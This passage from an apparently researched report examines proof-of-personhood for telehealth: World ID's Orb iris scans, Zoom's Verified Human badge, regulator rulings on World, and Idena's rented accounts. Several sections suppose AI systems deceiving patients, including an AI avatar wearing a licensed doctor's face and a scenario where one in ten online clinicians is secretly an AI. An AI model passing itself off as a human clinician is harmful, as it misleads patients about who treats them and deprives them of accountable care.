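Adler and colleagues consulted civil-liberties groups and set out many of the objections themselves. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential based on one. A hostile government could refuse credentials to dissidents. Others might dismiss what people without credentials write as the work of a bot. And people may speak less freely if they believe that a credential can identify them, even if it is mathematically guaranteed not to.

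Adler and colleagues reply that credentials should be optional where possible, that several issuers with different requirements would leave fewer people out, and that audits and published code would keep issuers honest. Their answer to the many groups that object to biometrics is that a credential doesn't have to use any. The reply about audits is the weakest, because they list as an open question how users without expertise in cryptography could confirm that issuers and services keep their privacy promises. The woman who preferred email had the same doubt.

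Whether a personhood credential improves privacy depends on what it replaces. Adler and colleagues fear that without such credentials, institutions overwhelmed by AI-driven deception will demand full identification, and they point to a Chinese proposal for a national system that would tie online activity to legal identities. A personhood credential would clearly be more private than that. But on a forum that now requires no proof, it would be a new demand, and such demands can spread. In India, for example, the Supreme Court had to rule that banks may not require Aadhaar details from people opening an account.

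Clinicians have less anonymity to lose than most people, since they already give their names to licensing bodies and usually to their patients. The objections to personhood credentials are stronger when patients have to prove that they are people.

### Patients who stay anonymous

A clinic may also want to know whether a patient is real. Suppose a sexual-health service offers free test kits by post to a collection point and asks for no names. Software could order thousands of kits under invented identities. If the service accepted one order per nullifier, each credential holder could get one kit without revealing who they were. Adler and colleagues propose the same approach for free trials and for aid that fraudulent AI-powered requests might drain, but warn that any extra step can also put off people entitled to help. People without a credential should have another way to get a test.

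The clinic could even keep a medical record under the nullifier, which stays the same on each visit, so the patient's allergies and earlier results would be there next time without a name attached. But a card payment, a delivery address or a face on a video call would end the anonymity, and the medical history itself might too. If the patient did stay anonymous, the clinic wouldn't know where to send an ambulance in an emergency.

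There are signs that many patients would not want this. One participant in Ide and Sharma's study considered her health care provider accounts among the most sensitive, and for those she preferred a face scan or video call together with a passport or residence permit. She worried that somebody else might get into her records, and a stronger identity check seemed to her the best protection. A person seeking treatment for addiction in a small town might weigh the risks differently.

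Unlinkability also creates a clinical risk. A patient who collects sedatives from five online clinics would have five unrelated nullifiers, so no clinic could tell from them that the patient was also using the other four. Two services can compare visitors only if the phone hashes the same name for both, so the clinics could agree on one shared name to use whenever a patient asks for a sedative. The patient would then have the same nullifier at all five for sedative requests and separate ones for everything else. This is mathematically possible, but no source describes a clinic that does it. Somebody would still have to decide which drugs to treat this way, and patients would have to trust that the list stayed short.

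## The "Verified Human" badge in Zoom calls

Personhood credentials were still mostly a proposal when Adler and colleagues described them, but one, World ID, was already in use. About 18 million people now have a World ID. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded World, the project behind it. World started out as Worldcoin and gave a new cryptocurrency to people who let it scan their eyes. The company Tools for Humanity builds the technology.

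Since October 2026, someone with a World ID can also get a badge on their picture in a Zoom call. The badge is more useful to a patient than a personhood credential alone because it relates to the face on the screen, while the credential shows only that somebody once proved they were human.

### The fraud that sells the badge

World promotes the badge by citing a 2024 fraud, which *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) recounts in the company's words. An employee of the engineering firm Arup joined a video call in which every other participant was a deepfake, and then transferred $25.6 million. According to The Next Web (2026), deepfake fraud cost businesses more than $200 million in the first quarter of 2025.

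Arup could have protected itself with badges more easily than a patient can. A company can enrol all its staff and tell them to distrust any colleague who appears without a badge, but a patient meeting a telehealth doctor for the first time doesn't know whether that doctor should have one.

### In front of the Orb

A person enrols by standing in front of an Orb, a chrome sphere with cameras inside. WorldDAO's *The Orb*, a copy of a chapter from World's 2023 white paper, explains how it works. A wide-angle camera finds the eyes, and a moving mirror points a telephoto camera at each one. The Orb photographs the irises in near-infrared light, which shows detail in brown eyes that an ordinary camera tends to miss. Programs on the device also use images from a depth camera and a thermal camera to check whether a living person is there.

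Phones would have been far cheaper than the Orb, but World judged them too easy to fool. A thief unlocking a stolen phone has to look like its owner, whereas someone seeking a second World ID only has to look unlike everyone already enrolled, so almost any convincing fake eye would work. On many phones, an attacker could also replace the camera's picture with a synthetic one. The Orb signs its results with a key held in a secure chip, so the servers can reject anything sent from an attacker's laptop.

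If someone did take control of an Orb, they could create credentials for people who don't exist. WorldDAO's *World ID*, another chapter of the white paper, says the foundation that oversees the project could block every credential from that device. Honest people with blocked credentials would have to visit another Orb.

After the scan, the Orb encrypts the images and sends them to the person's phone, according to World's summary in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*. The phone also stores the credential, which uses zero-knowledge proofs and nullifiers.

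### Searching for the same eyes

Before it issues the credential, World must check whether the person already has one. The Orb turns each iris into an iris code, a string of 12,800 ones and zeros. WorldDAO's *Biometrics* describes how software passes wave-shaped filters over the picture and records where in its cycle the response falls at each point. This captures the texture of the iris rather than its brightness, so the code changes little with the lighting.

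Two pictures of one eye never give exactly the same code, so the system measures the distance between two codes, which is the fraction of readable bits that differ. Suppose a code had only 12 bits and an eyelash hid two of them. If one of the other ten differed, the distance would be 1/10, or 0.1. Codes from different people differ in about half their bits, so their distance is around 0.5. The system reports a match when the distance falls below a set threshold.

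A tilted head would shift the whole code, so the system tries each code in 31 slightly different rotations, for both eyes. With 17.9 million people enrolled, that comes to about 1.1 billion comparisons for each newcomer. In *Large-Scale MPC*, Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues (2024) reached 4.29 billion comparisons per second with a design they built for World, so a search of this size would take about a quarter of a second.

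That design also splits each iris code among three parties, so no readable copy is kept in one place. The parties run the search together without seeing the codes. To hide the number 1, for example, the Orb could pick 523 and 88 at random, then choose 390 so that the three numbers total 1,001, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 1,000. Each party gets one of the three numbers and can't learn anything about the original from it alone.

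The system is a database that no single party can read, although World's publicity tends to say that there is no central database. The privacy guarantee assumes that at least two of the three parties are honest. The version that Bloemen and colleagues tested assumes that all three follow the protocol, even if one tries to learn what it can from the data it sees.

*BioBind* points out a different limit. Splitting the codes doesn't determine how the system ties a search, a new database entry and a credential to the same scan, or how it handles simultaneous requests. If the system checked two scans of one person against the database before storing either, both could appear new. World's other software may well prevent this, but the published search protocol doesn't.

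### How many newcomers the search turns away

A search this large can also reject honest people whose codes happen to resemble a stranger's. If *f* is the chance that two different people's codes match, and *N* people have enrolled, a newcomer avoids every false match with probability (1 − *f*)^*N*, so the chance of wrongly rejecting the newcomer is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*.

In 2023 World reported that its algorithm performed about as well as one by John Daugman, who pioneered iris recognition, with a false-match rate of 1.1 in 10 million for a single eye. With *N* at 17.9 million, the formula gives 1 − (1 − 0.00000011)^17,900,000, so a system that compared only one eye would turn away about 86% of honest applicants.

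Using both eyes can make this much better or somewhat worse, depending on the rule for combining their results. The figures below assume that errors in the two eyes are independent and use Daugman's rate of 14 in 100,000 for failing to recognise an enrolled eye.

| Rule | Honest newcomers wrongly rejected | Repeat enrollers who get through |
|---|---|---|
| Reject if either eye matches | About 98% | About 1 in 51 million |
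| Reject only if both eyes match | About 1 in 4.6 million | About 1 in 3,600 |

WorldDAO concludes that a system for billions of people must require a match on both eyes. Bloemen and colleagues seem to describe the stricter rule, where a match on either eye is enough, since they present the second eye as protection against missing a duplicate. But World can't be combining that rule with its 2023 error rate, or it could hardly enrol anyone today.

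Even if one in 3,600 people who tried to cheat got a second World ID, it would hardly matter to a patient, because a doctor with two World IDs is still a doctor. The ordinary face photo that the Orb takes at the same visit is what helps the patient.

### Three pictures of one face

Zoom (2026) announced the badge on 17 April 2026. World calls the technology behind it Deep Face, and Biometric Update's *World’s latest phone-sized updates throw doubt on future of big shiny Orb* describes an earlier pilot as a small app. The check compares three pictures:

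1. The face image that the Orb took and signed at enrolment, now stored on the holder's phone.
2. A selfie that the holder takes in World's app during the check, which includes a liveness test.
3. A frame of the video that everyone else on the call can see.

The selfie has to match the Orb's image, so a colleague who borrows the phone can't pass. The video frame has to match too, which prevents the holder from taking the selfie while somebody else appears on the call. If the system skipped the selfie, a stranger with the holder's phone could pass by showing a deepfake of the holder.

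During the call, the check compares only faces, which can be less distinctive than irises. Identical twins have different irises, so both could enrol, but one might pass a face check meant for the other.

When all three pictures match, a badge appears on the person's video tile. Everyone on the call can see it, whether or not they use World, so the patient with the red eye wouldn't need an app or an iris scan to see the provider's badge.

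Hosts can also turn on a waiting room that admits people only after they pass the check. In telehealth the host is normally the clinic or the platform, so the patient doesn't control this setting. If it applied to everyone on the call, it would shut out nearly all patients, because they have never visited an Orb.

The other option, which lets participants ask someone to verify themselves during the call, could be more useful to patients. A patient who became suspicious after ten minutes could ask then, and an enrolled doctor could respond with a selfie. Asking a doctor to do this might be awkward, but it takes less effort than finding the doctor's practice and phoning the receptionist.

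Zoom says it receives no personal data from the check. The comparison takes place on the holder's device, and Zoom and its business customers get only an attestation that the participant is human and matches their enrolment. This protects a clinician's privacy from Zoom better than if Zoom collected the face images itself. The iris scan raises harder privacy questions, and regulators in several countries have ordered World to stop or restrict it.

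Deep Face has an advantage over software that searches a video for signs of forgery. That software did poorly on live calls and has to keep up with every improvement in the fakes. A stranger impersonating an enrolled doctor in a Deep Face check needs her phone and her live face as well as a good deepfake. Zoom has its own deepfake detection and recommends using it alongside Deep Face.

### At nine in the morning and at two in the afternoon

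A clinician doesn't have to repeat the check for each patient. According to Torpey, one check keeps the badge active on that Zoom account for 24 hours by default, or up to 30 days if the employer extends it. The table compares what the badge supports when the clinician passes the check at 9 a.m. with what it still supports when a patient sees it at 2 p.m.

| Claim | At 9 a.m., during the check | At 2 p.m., with the badge still showing |
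|---|---|---|
| Humanity at enrolment | Yes, if the Orb worked properly | Yes |
| Uniqueness | Yes, within World ID | Yes |
| Holder binding | Yes, unless the holder cooperates in a deception or someone tampers with the phone | Only if nobody else is using the account |
| Presence | Largely, for the same reasons | No |
| Licence | No | No |
| Authorship | No | No |

The Brightside case shows why the gap matters. Suppose Peggy Randolph had passed the check each morning and then let her wife take over the account. World's published settings suggest that the badge would have stayed on the account while her wife saw patients. If a patient had asked for a fresh check, her wife would have failed because her face wouldn't have matched Randolph's enrolment.

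The wife might still have passed with a World ID of her own, since she was a unique human and the face on the screen was hers. A World ID doesn't contain a name, and Forrester notes that the Orb proves that someone is human but "is not an identity provider". Yet World promises to confirm that the person on the call is the verified human "who is expected", and *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) reports that the badge signals that people are who they claim to be.

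The badge can show that the caller is the expected person only if somebody has already linked each Zoom account to the right World ID. An employer with an Orb in the office could do this by watching its staff enrol. A telehealth company could do the same and check each doctor's licence at the same time. The badge would then be much more informative, but the patient would again have to trust the company.

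Even if a doctor had to pass a fresh check before every consultation, she could leave the room afterwards, as she can after logging in with a German licence card.

### A doctor who fakes her own face

The three-way match works best against an outsider imitating someone. It looks weaker when the holder herself wants to deceive the patient, because she can provide her real face and phone whenever the check requires them.

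A licensed doctor who has enrolled at an Orb could let an AI avatar with her face and voice run her consultations. The Orb's image would be genuine, and so would the selfie she takes when the app asks for one. The frame from the call would show the avatar, but it should match the other two pictures because the avatar looks like her, and a better avatar would match more reliably. The frame should also match if an unlicensed assistant did the talking behind a live deepfake of the doctor's face.

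This inference rests on the published design, not on a reported attack. Zoom says the integration checks for liveness and presence, and the companies may have safeguards they have not disclosed. But neither Zoom's announcement nor World's release describes a test of whether the frame from the call is synthetic. World says the integration "analyzes video only, not audio", so this check would not detect a cloned voice.

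World acknowledged part of the difficulty in 2023, before it released its selfie check. WorldDAO explains that a user's phone can't be fully trusted to run the right code or to pass on a real camera picture, so it recommends face authentication on a phone only for "applications with lower stakes". For anything more serious, the white paper proposed that people return to an Orb, as they might visit a notary. A medical consultation doesn't seem to be a lower-stakes application, and few doctors would visit an Orb between appointments. World was then researching ways for a phone to prove that it had run the face comparison correctly, and its security may have improved since.

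The white paper also acknowledges that the system can't completely prevent collusion. World's designers were thinking of people who take bribes to vote a certain way, but a doctor who lets an avatar use her face would be colluding too.

Neither World's nor Zoom's announcement gives a measured error rate for the check, either the share of deepfakes that get through or the share of real people who fail. At the launch event in April, World showed the audience a deepfake of its co-founder Alex Blania, and the real Blania then passed the selfie check from a hospital bed, according to Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie biometrics*. This demonstrated how the check is supposed to work, using one deepfake and one cooperative user. A useful test would include masked surgeons, poor connections and doctors who try to cheat.

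Least Authority's *Mobile IrisCode Self-Custody Upgrade* (2025) is an independent security audit of a World software component that handles iris codes on phones. Such an audit can find programming errors in the component, but it can't establish how often Deep Face accepts an avatar.

### A selfie without an Orb

Patients could easily confuse Deep Face with World's Selfie Check, which also uses a selfie but proves less. Selfie Check includes a liveness test and is the lowest of World ID's three levels of assurance. The middle level relies on an official identity document, and the highest requires an Orb.

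Deep Face checks whether the person using the phone and appearing on the call is the person the Orb scanned. Selfie Check has no Orb image to compare with, so it relies much more on the phone's ability to tell a live face from a synthetic one. World doubted this ability when it decided to build the Orb.

Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that each company that uses World ID decides which verification level it requires. A telehealth site could truthfully advertise that its clinicians had "verified with World ID" even if they had only taken a selfie. Patients would need to know which level the site had chosen, and few will have heard that there are levels.

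### What World ID 4.0 changed

World released the badge alongside World ID 4.0, a redesign of the whole credential. The older version depended on a key on one device. The new version gives each person an account that can have several keys, so a doctor could use both a phone and a tablet, replace a stolen key, and recover the account after losing a phone.

Recovery had been a weak point. The white paper warned that a replacement credential could come with new nullifiers, which might let suspended people return. A lasting account could in principle solve this, but World's announcement doesn't explain what now happens to old suspensions after recovery.

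The redesign also introduced single-use nullifiers, so that a service can't use them to track someone from visit to visit. This protects privacy, but a returning patient could no longer rely on a matching nullifier to recognise last month's credential.

World's redesign includes sessions, which let a service confirm that "the same verified human" is present throughout an interaction. This may be the most useful part of the redesign for a clinic if sessions check the person repeatedly. If a session shows only that the same key is still in use, it would be no better than a login that stays open.

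The redesign became World's main defence against criticism from Matt Moynahan, whose company, GetReal Security, sells protection against deepfakes and so competes for the same customers. Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t buying it* reports his argument that World built its system to hand out digital IDs to consumers in exchange for cryptocurrency, not to protect companies. He also objects that the system depends on special hardware and one type of biometric, and that it verifies people only at a single point in time.

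World replies that companies need not depend on one device because accounts can have several keys, that they can respond to a theft by replacing keys, and that sessions provide continuity. This answers the complaint about lost or stolen keys reasonably well. It is a much weaker answer to the complaint about special hardware, since the highest level of verification requires visiting an Orb. Moynahan's objection about timing also still holds for the product's default settings in Zoom, where a badge lasts 24 hours after one selfie, which is hard to reconcile with World's claim of continuity.

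His remark about cryptocurrency is less persuasive as a technical argument. People enrolling for money do have more reason to cheat, but the Orb's designers added sensors for that reason. A system built to resist cheating by strangers seeking cryptocurrency might work quite well for doctors in an office.

### Banks before clinics

Zoom listed healthcare consultations as a use from the start, along with financial approvals and executive decisions. Biometric Update's *Zoom opens beta for World ID deepfake verification in enterprise meetings* repeated the suggestion in May 2026, when Zoom was inviting organisations to test the product. It also reported that some observers doubted whether a system with World's origins would suit heavily regulated sectors.

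World ID for Zoom became available to all Zoom enterprise customers on 18 October 2026. The first partners World named were Bain Capital, OpenExchange, Outtake, Pantera Capital and VanEck Funds. Most are financial firms, and none is a hospital, clinic or telehealth company.

Interest from Pantera and Bain Capital's crypto arm is also weaker evidence of demand than it appears. Torpey reports that both had bought World's cryptocurrency, so they stand to gain if World succeeds. The October announcement named no bank as a customer, even though World had designed a wider set of products for banks.

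World has made enrolment easier for office workers by offering to install an Orb at their workplace. This suits an investment firm whose staff share an office, but many telehealth clinicians work from home, in different states, and some do a few evening shifts a month. World has also added Orbs in New York, Los Angeles and San Francisco and started a service that brings one to groups on request, but a psychiatrist in rural Montana might still have to travel a long way to enrol.

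Some clinicians will refuse for other reasons. An iris can't be changed the way a password can, and World's connection to Altman makes some people uneasy because his other company, OpenAI, makes tools that produce realistic fake video. Tiago Sada of Tools for Humanity answers that "you don't have to give Sam or any of us your photo" and that anyone can inspect the code. But inspecting the code requires expertise. A doctor who had to enrol to keep her job could also fairly question whether she had consented freely.

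### When almost nobody has a badge

By April 2026, about 17.9 million people had enrolled with World, roughly 0.2% of the world's population. About 1.1 million of them were in North America, or 0.3% of the population of the United States and Canada. Nobody has published a figure for clinicians. If they enrol at about the same rate as everyone else, about two in every 1,000 have a World ID.

If one in ten online clinicians is secretly an AI, as assumed earlier, patients in 1,000 consultations would meet 900 humans and 100 AIs. Even if every human with a World ID used the badge and no AI ever got one, only about two of the 900 humans would have a badge. The other 898 humans and all 100 AIs would appear without one.

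If a patient then saw no badge, the chance that the clinician was an AI would be 100 in 998, or 10.02%, compared with 10% before the patient looked for one. The missing badge is almost useless as a warning, even though the check in this example never makes a mistake.

Coverage would have to be very high before that changed much:

| Share of human clinicians with a badge | Humans without a badge | AIs without a badge | Chance that a clinician without a badge is an AI |
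|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 898 | 100 | 10% |
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 18% |
| 90% | 90 | 100 | 53% |
| 99% | 9 | 100 | 92% |

If a patient left every call in which the clinician had no badge, almost half of those calls would be with a real doctor, even when nine in ten human clinicians had badges. Those doctors would include people who object to iris scans, live far from an Orb or have a phone that has run out of battery.

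One telehealth platform can adopt the badge for all its clinicians much sooner than the whole profession can. If it required every clinician to pass the check before each appointment and told patients so, a missing badge would be a good reason to end the call. Patients on other platforms still couldn't infer anything from a missing badge, and a fraudulent platform could display a fake blue badge.

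## Courts and regulators on World's iris scans

Patients can infer little from a missing badge unless nearly every clinician has enrolled, and enrolling at the highest level requires an iris scan. Courts and regulators in several countries have examined how World obtains those scans and what it keeps. None of these cases concerned a clinic, but a clinic that asked staff or patients to enrol would face the same problems.

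### Fifty dollars for a scan

World paid people in Kenya tokens worth about 7,000 shillings, or $50, to enrol. More than 350,000 people enrolled within a week of the launch there, according to *Kenya High Court's Worldcoin Determination*, a commentary from CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. The Katiba Institute, which campaigns for constitutional rights, and four other organisations took the companies behind World to court.

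In *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), Judge Roselyne Aburili of the High Court of Kenya ruled against the companies on 5 May. She found that they had begun collecting scans without valid registration and had continued after the data protection commissioner told them to restrict their processing. The companies said they had submitted a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks, but she held that they had not carried one out as the law requires.

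Kenyan law also requires consent to be free, specific and informed, and Aburili found that the consent World obtained was none of these. Her reasoning about the tokens is partly conjecture, because it relies on what people "might have felt" they had to do to get the reward. Her finding about the staff at the Orbs is harder to dispute. They had often installed the app and accepted the terms on people's behalf, and a person cannot give informed consent that way.

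Aburili gave the companies seven days to destroy the Kenyan data under the commissioner's supervision. She also barred them from collecting more without an adequate assessment or by offering cryptocurrency in exchange for consent. World could therefore resume collecting if it stopped paying people and met the other legal requirements. Katiba Institute later welcomed the deletion. A separate criminal investigation had already ended in June 2024 without further police action, as Nairobi Law Monthly's *Worldcoin deletes Kenyans iris data after High Court ruling* reports.

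### Brazil separates the payment from the scan

Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, suspended payments for World's iris scans in January 2025 but left the scans themselves legal. It rejected the company's appeal in February. The company then tried twice to keep some form of payment.

In March the company proposed moving the tokens to a separate mini-app, releasing them gradually and training staff at the Orbs not to discuss them. Miola (2025), one of the authority's directors, rejected this in the opinion *Voto Nº 11/2025/DIR-IM/CD* because the order was to end the payment, not to separate it from the scan. The company had also wanted to change its legal ground from consent to fraud prevention. Miola objected that people can withdraw consent but may have no such right under another ground, and that a company under investigation over the quality of its consent could not simply switch.

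In May the company proposed a referral scheme. People would get nothing for their own scan, but from a day later they could earn tokens for each friend they invited who enrolled. The ANPD's technical staff thought this complied with the order. Sabbat (2025), in *Voto Nº 19/2025/DIR-AS/CD*, disagreed because each payment would still depend on somebody's iris scan. Two other directors agreed with him in August 2025, so the ban on payments stayed in force while the wider investigation continued.

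World's case for paying people to enrol has some merit. Enrolment is voluntary, and people accept money for taking part in drug trials, which can carry greater physical risks. A ban on payment also denies income to people who understand the exchange and want it. The Brazilian directors answered that many people seemed not to know they were creating a global digital identity, and that the enrolment points were concentrated in poorer areas. Better explanations might solve the first problem, but someone who needs the money for food would still find it hard to refuse.

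The Philippine regulator went further than Brazil's. Digital Policy Alert's *National Privacy Commission issued cease and desist order against Tools for Humanity* dates the order to 23 September 2025. Ronda's *NPC halts TFH biometrics collection* (2025) reports that the company had 31 Orb locations and had been offering between 2,000 pesos and $100 in cryptocurrency. The regulator called the payments undue influence. GMA News' *NPC orders Tools for Humanity to stop operations over data privacy concerns* reports that it also considered iris scans "excessive and not necessary" for proving that someone is human.

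The second objection would apply even if nobody were paid. The company said it would ask the regulator to reconsider and warned that the order could deny millions of Filipinos protection from scams, according to the Daily Tribune's *Tech firm to appeal NPC privacy order* (2025).

Spain suspended World's scans in 2024 after complaints about issues including the collection of children's biometrics. A court rejected World's challenge. The company then agreed to stay out of Spain until the end of that year or until Bavaria's regulator finished its review, according to Biometric Update's *Worldcoin calls truce with AEPD ahead of GDPR compliance decision*. Sabbat also lists investigations by the French, British, Portuguese and South Korean authorities.

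### What Bavaria found in the database

World's European subsidiary is in Munich, so the Bavarian authority led the European investigation. Its decision of December 2024, BayLDA (2025), deals mainly with what happens to an iris code after enrolment.

World asked people for consent to compare their code with those already in the database. It then kept the code and compared it with every later newcomer's, but justified this by its "legitimate interest" in preventing double enrolment rather than by consent. At the time of the original investigation, the app told users they could not delete the code.

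BayLDA ruled that World also needed explicit consent to keep and continue using the codes, and had to erase them on request. It ordered the foundation behind World to delete the codes collected through the European subsidiary, and reprimanded the foundation for storing iris codes in readable form from July 2023 to May 2024.

According to BayLDA's *First results of the “Worldcoin” investigation* (2024), the orders take effect only when the decision becomes final, and World told the authority it would appeal. In its October 2025 *Anregung einer amtswegigen Prüfung von „Worldcoin“*, the Austrian digital rights group epicenter.works asked Austria's regulator to consider urgent temporary measures.

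### Comparing codes that nobody can read

During the investigation, World stopped keeping iris codes in a readable database and began splitting each code between parties, using a technique called secure multi-party computation. The version BayLDA described had two parties.

Suppose an enrolled person's code is 1 0 1 1 and a newcomer's is 1 0 0 1. The codes differ in one place, so the answer should be 1.

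1. At enrolment, the system splits each digit of the code into two random-looking numbers whose sum ends in that digit. Party A stores 7, 4, 9, 2 and party B stores 4, 6, 2, 9. The first digit, for example, is 1 because 7 + 4 = 11.
2. When the newcomer arrives, each party adds its numbers wherever the newcomer's code has a 0 and subtracts them wherever it has a 1. Party A gets −7 + 4 + 9 − 2 = 4, and party B gets −4 + 6 + 2 − 9 = −5.
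3. One party adds the two results and the number of 1s in the newcomer's code, which is 2. The total is 4 − 5 + 2 = 1, the correct answer. In other cases a multiple of ten may be left over from the splitting, and the party drops it.

Neither party could read the enrolled code from its own numbers, but in this version both saw the newcomer's code in readable form. Both also worked on the foundation's instructions and used Amazon's cloud. World argued that splitting the codes had made them anonymous, so it had no duty to erase the pieces. BayLDA disagreed, partly because the foundation could have the pieces put back together and the system still recognised each person's iris, as it was designed to do.

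Damien Kieran, the company's chief privacy officer, replied that the decision concerned old processes, according to Biometric Update's *World does not comply with GDPR says German regulator*. The codes are now split into three pieces, and the design by Bloemen and colleagues also splits the newcomer's code. If independent organisations hold the pieces, BayLDA's first reason weakens, and the authority acknowledged that such an arrangement might be judged differently. Its second reason would still apply, because a system that no longer recognised enrolled people couldn't stop them from enrolling again.

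### Forgetting someone who must not come back

World told BayLDA that having to rely on consent would defeat the purpose of the system, and that letting users have their codes erased had already made it less useful. Someone banned from a service can have their iris code erased, enrol at an Orb as a new person and return with a new credential. A waiting period before re-enrolment would slow them down, but World could enforce it only by keeping the code during the wait.

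Kenya's order may have had this side effect on a large scale. If World destroyed the Kenyan codes but left those people's World IDs working, each of them could enrol again elsewhere and have two World IDs. This is an inference from the design, and World may have cancelled the old IDs.

The conflict matters for a cryptocurrency that pays each person once, but much less for a clinic. A telehealth platform that dismisses a doctor has her name and licence number, so it can refuse her next application without keeping her iris data. The iris database exists to establish uniqueness, which is the least important of the six claims to a patient.

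### World's replies

World makes three main points in its defence. Each answers part of the criticism.

| World's reply | What it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| It deletes the eye images or leaves them on the user's phone | The fear of a central store of photographs | The system still keeps data derived from the irises |
| It splits each iris code among several parties | Theft from any one party | Consent, erasure, and what happens if the parties work together |
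| It doesn't ask for a name | Linking a World ID to a legal identity at enrolment | The iris code itself singles out one person |

World also argued that outsiders couldn't match an iris code to a face because they would need an Orb and World's own software. BayLDA thought a sharp photograph from social media might be enough. World may be right that most snapshots wouldn't be, especially those of brown eyes. But the foundation has Orbs, so it could match a code to a person by scanning their eyes again.

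The lack of names also makes it harder to keep children out. When BayLDA investigated, users had to confirm that they were at least 18, which a 15-year-old could also do. Staff could check identity documents without recording them, but that would exclude adults who have none, and World promotes its system partly as a way to avoid showing documents. BayLDA left the protection of minors to separate proceedings.

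None of the three replies addresses payment, which also created a market for World IDs. In May 2023, news outlets reported that sellers in China were offering IDs enrolled by people in Cambodia, Kenya and elsewhere for $30 or less. The company acknowledged that some people had been paid to enrol and have the ID delivered to a stranger's app. In such cases the Orb correctly scans a real human, but holder binding fails from the start because the ID goes to someone else.

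World's main countermeasure against people buying IDs is to compare a selfie with the face picture that the Orb took. A buyer with a different face should fail this check, but it protects only services that request it. Account recovery may also deter buyers, because the seller could reclaim the ID. Neither measure helps much if the seller stays involved and takes a selfie whenever the buyer needs one.

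### A clinic that requires a scan

Suppose a telehealth company required its nurses to have an Orb credential to keep seeing patients. If $50 in tokens can make consent less than free, the threat of losing a salary surely can. Under European guidance, employees can rarely give free consent to an employer. The company could look for another legal ground, but it would then have to explain why it needed iris scans when a licence card, or a face check against a passport photo, could link a nurse to her account.

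Patients would be in an even weaker position, because someone with chest pain or a sick child will agree to almost anything to see a doctor. Patients under 18 couldn't get the credential without lying about their age.

Making the scan optional and offering another check that is just as quick is the obvious remedy, but it could make a missing badge less useful as a warning. That warning is useful only when almost every human clinician has a badge, which becomes less likely the more freely clinicians can refuse. I see no way around this for a whole profession, though one platform could accept several kinds of proof and show patients the same badge for all of them.

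Some people can't enrol. Aniridia, a rare condition, leaves people with little or no iris, and others have lost an eye to injury or cancer. One healthy eye may not be enough, because at the error rate World reported in 2023, a search on a single eye would wrongly reject most honest newcomers. World may have a better procedure for these people, but a clinic would need to know what it was before making the scan a condition of work.

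A clinician's ability to use World ID can also depend on where she lives. The Philippine order covers the World App as well as the Orbs. While it is in force, a nurse in Manila who works for a foreign telehealth company can't enrol locally, and she might be unable to use a World ID she already has.

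## Idena: verified people who rented out their accounts

The nurse in Manila could still prove that she is human on Idena, a blockchain network that requires no iris scan, identity document or name. She would need an invitation from a member, a computer with an internet connection and two free minutes at 11 p.m. on the evening of a test. Idena tests all its members at the same time, wherever they live, with puzzles that are supposed to be easy for people and hard for software.

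Idena launched in August 2019 to give every verified person one vote and an equal reward. Its verification tests did bring in real people. But Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman reported in *Compressed to 0* (2024) that 23 operators controlled at least about 40% of the accounts by May 2022, and that the largest of them openly paid people to take the tests.

### Six picture stories in two minutes

Each puzzle, called a flip, shows the same four pictures in two orders, and the member picks the order that tells a story. *FLIP Reasoning Challenge* (Plesner, Kuzhagaliyev and Wattenhofer, 2025) gives an example in which somebody takes flour, mixes it with other ingredients, fries the dough and ends up with pancakes. In the other order, the pictures make no sense.

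Members make the flips themselves. Each member gets two random words, thinks of a story that involves both and finds four pictures to tell it. Idena keeps the flips encrypted until the test starts, so nobody can solve them early. An answer counts as right if at least two thirds of the members who see the flip agree on it.

Idena's *FAQ* describes its test, called a validation ceremony. Members have less than two minutes to solve six puzzles called flips. They then spend up to half an hour on another 25 to 30, which settles the right answers and weeds out bad puzzles. To pass, a member needs 60% in the short part, 75% over the last ten short parts and 75% in the long part. Ceremonies take place every one to three weeks, and members who keep missing them lose their verified status.

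### Why everyone takes the test at once

Someone with two accounts would have to solve 12 flips in the two minutes, or one every ten seconds. Someone with three would have to solve 18, with less than seven seconds for each. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate, from what they describe as anecdotal evidence, that a few people can manage two accounts and very few can manage three.

If Idena held ceremonies at different hours to suit different time zones, one person could attend each with a different account. Douceur showed in 2002 that tests of this kind must reach everyone at the same moment. Borge and colleagues proposed a party where the organisers solve the same problem by closing the doors. In the talk *Coercion resistance* (2025), Ford describes Idena's ceremonies as "virtual pseudonym parties".

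The fixed time is inconvenient for many people. The ceremony starts at 8 a.m. in San Francisco in summer and at midnight in Tokyo, and a surgeon operating at that hour will miss it. Established members can miss two ceremonies in a row without losing their accounts. Idena says that "for now" it cannot validate people whose disabilities prevent them from solving flips, and it hopes outside developers will build an alternative such as audio flips.

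### Savings that make an account hard to sell

Idena locks 20% of an established account's earnings. The owner can withdraw the locked earnings only by closing the account, which ends its verified status.

Suppose an account has earned 500 coins, so 100 are locked. The owner sells it by giving the buyer the private key, but can keep a copy, close the account the next day and take the 100 coins. A sensible buyer won't pay much for an account that can disappear like this, and the risk grows with the number of locked coins. The buyer also has to find someone to pass the test every few weeks.

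Idena claims on its home page, *Validated identities*, that an identity "can not be bought and sold". Ohlhaver and colleagues agree that Idena's design limited the kind of trading that has affected World IDs. But it did little to stop people from renting out their accounts. An account holder who is paid at every ceremony has a reason to keep coming back, and can't close the account or take the savings if the operator has the only key.

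### How the researchers found the operators

Some members' accounts were sending their earnings to the same address, in batches and at the same time, which suggested that one person or program had the keys to all of them. Altered versions of Idena's software then appeared that let people take the test without seeing a key. In December 2020, a Russian operator told the Idena team about running a "human pool" of more than 500 people, who received local currency for taking the tests or recruiting others to take them.

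Idena tried putting watermarks on the puzzles to alert people whose accounts somebody else controlled, but few reacted. In March 2021, Idena instead allowed accounts to join a pool openly. The pool's operator collected most of the rewards for all its accounts but had only one vote. This made the pools visible, but also cheaper to run, because an operator no longer had to run a separate program for each account.

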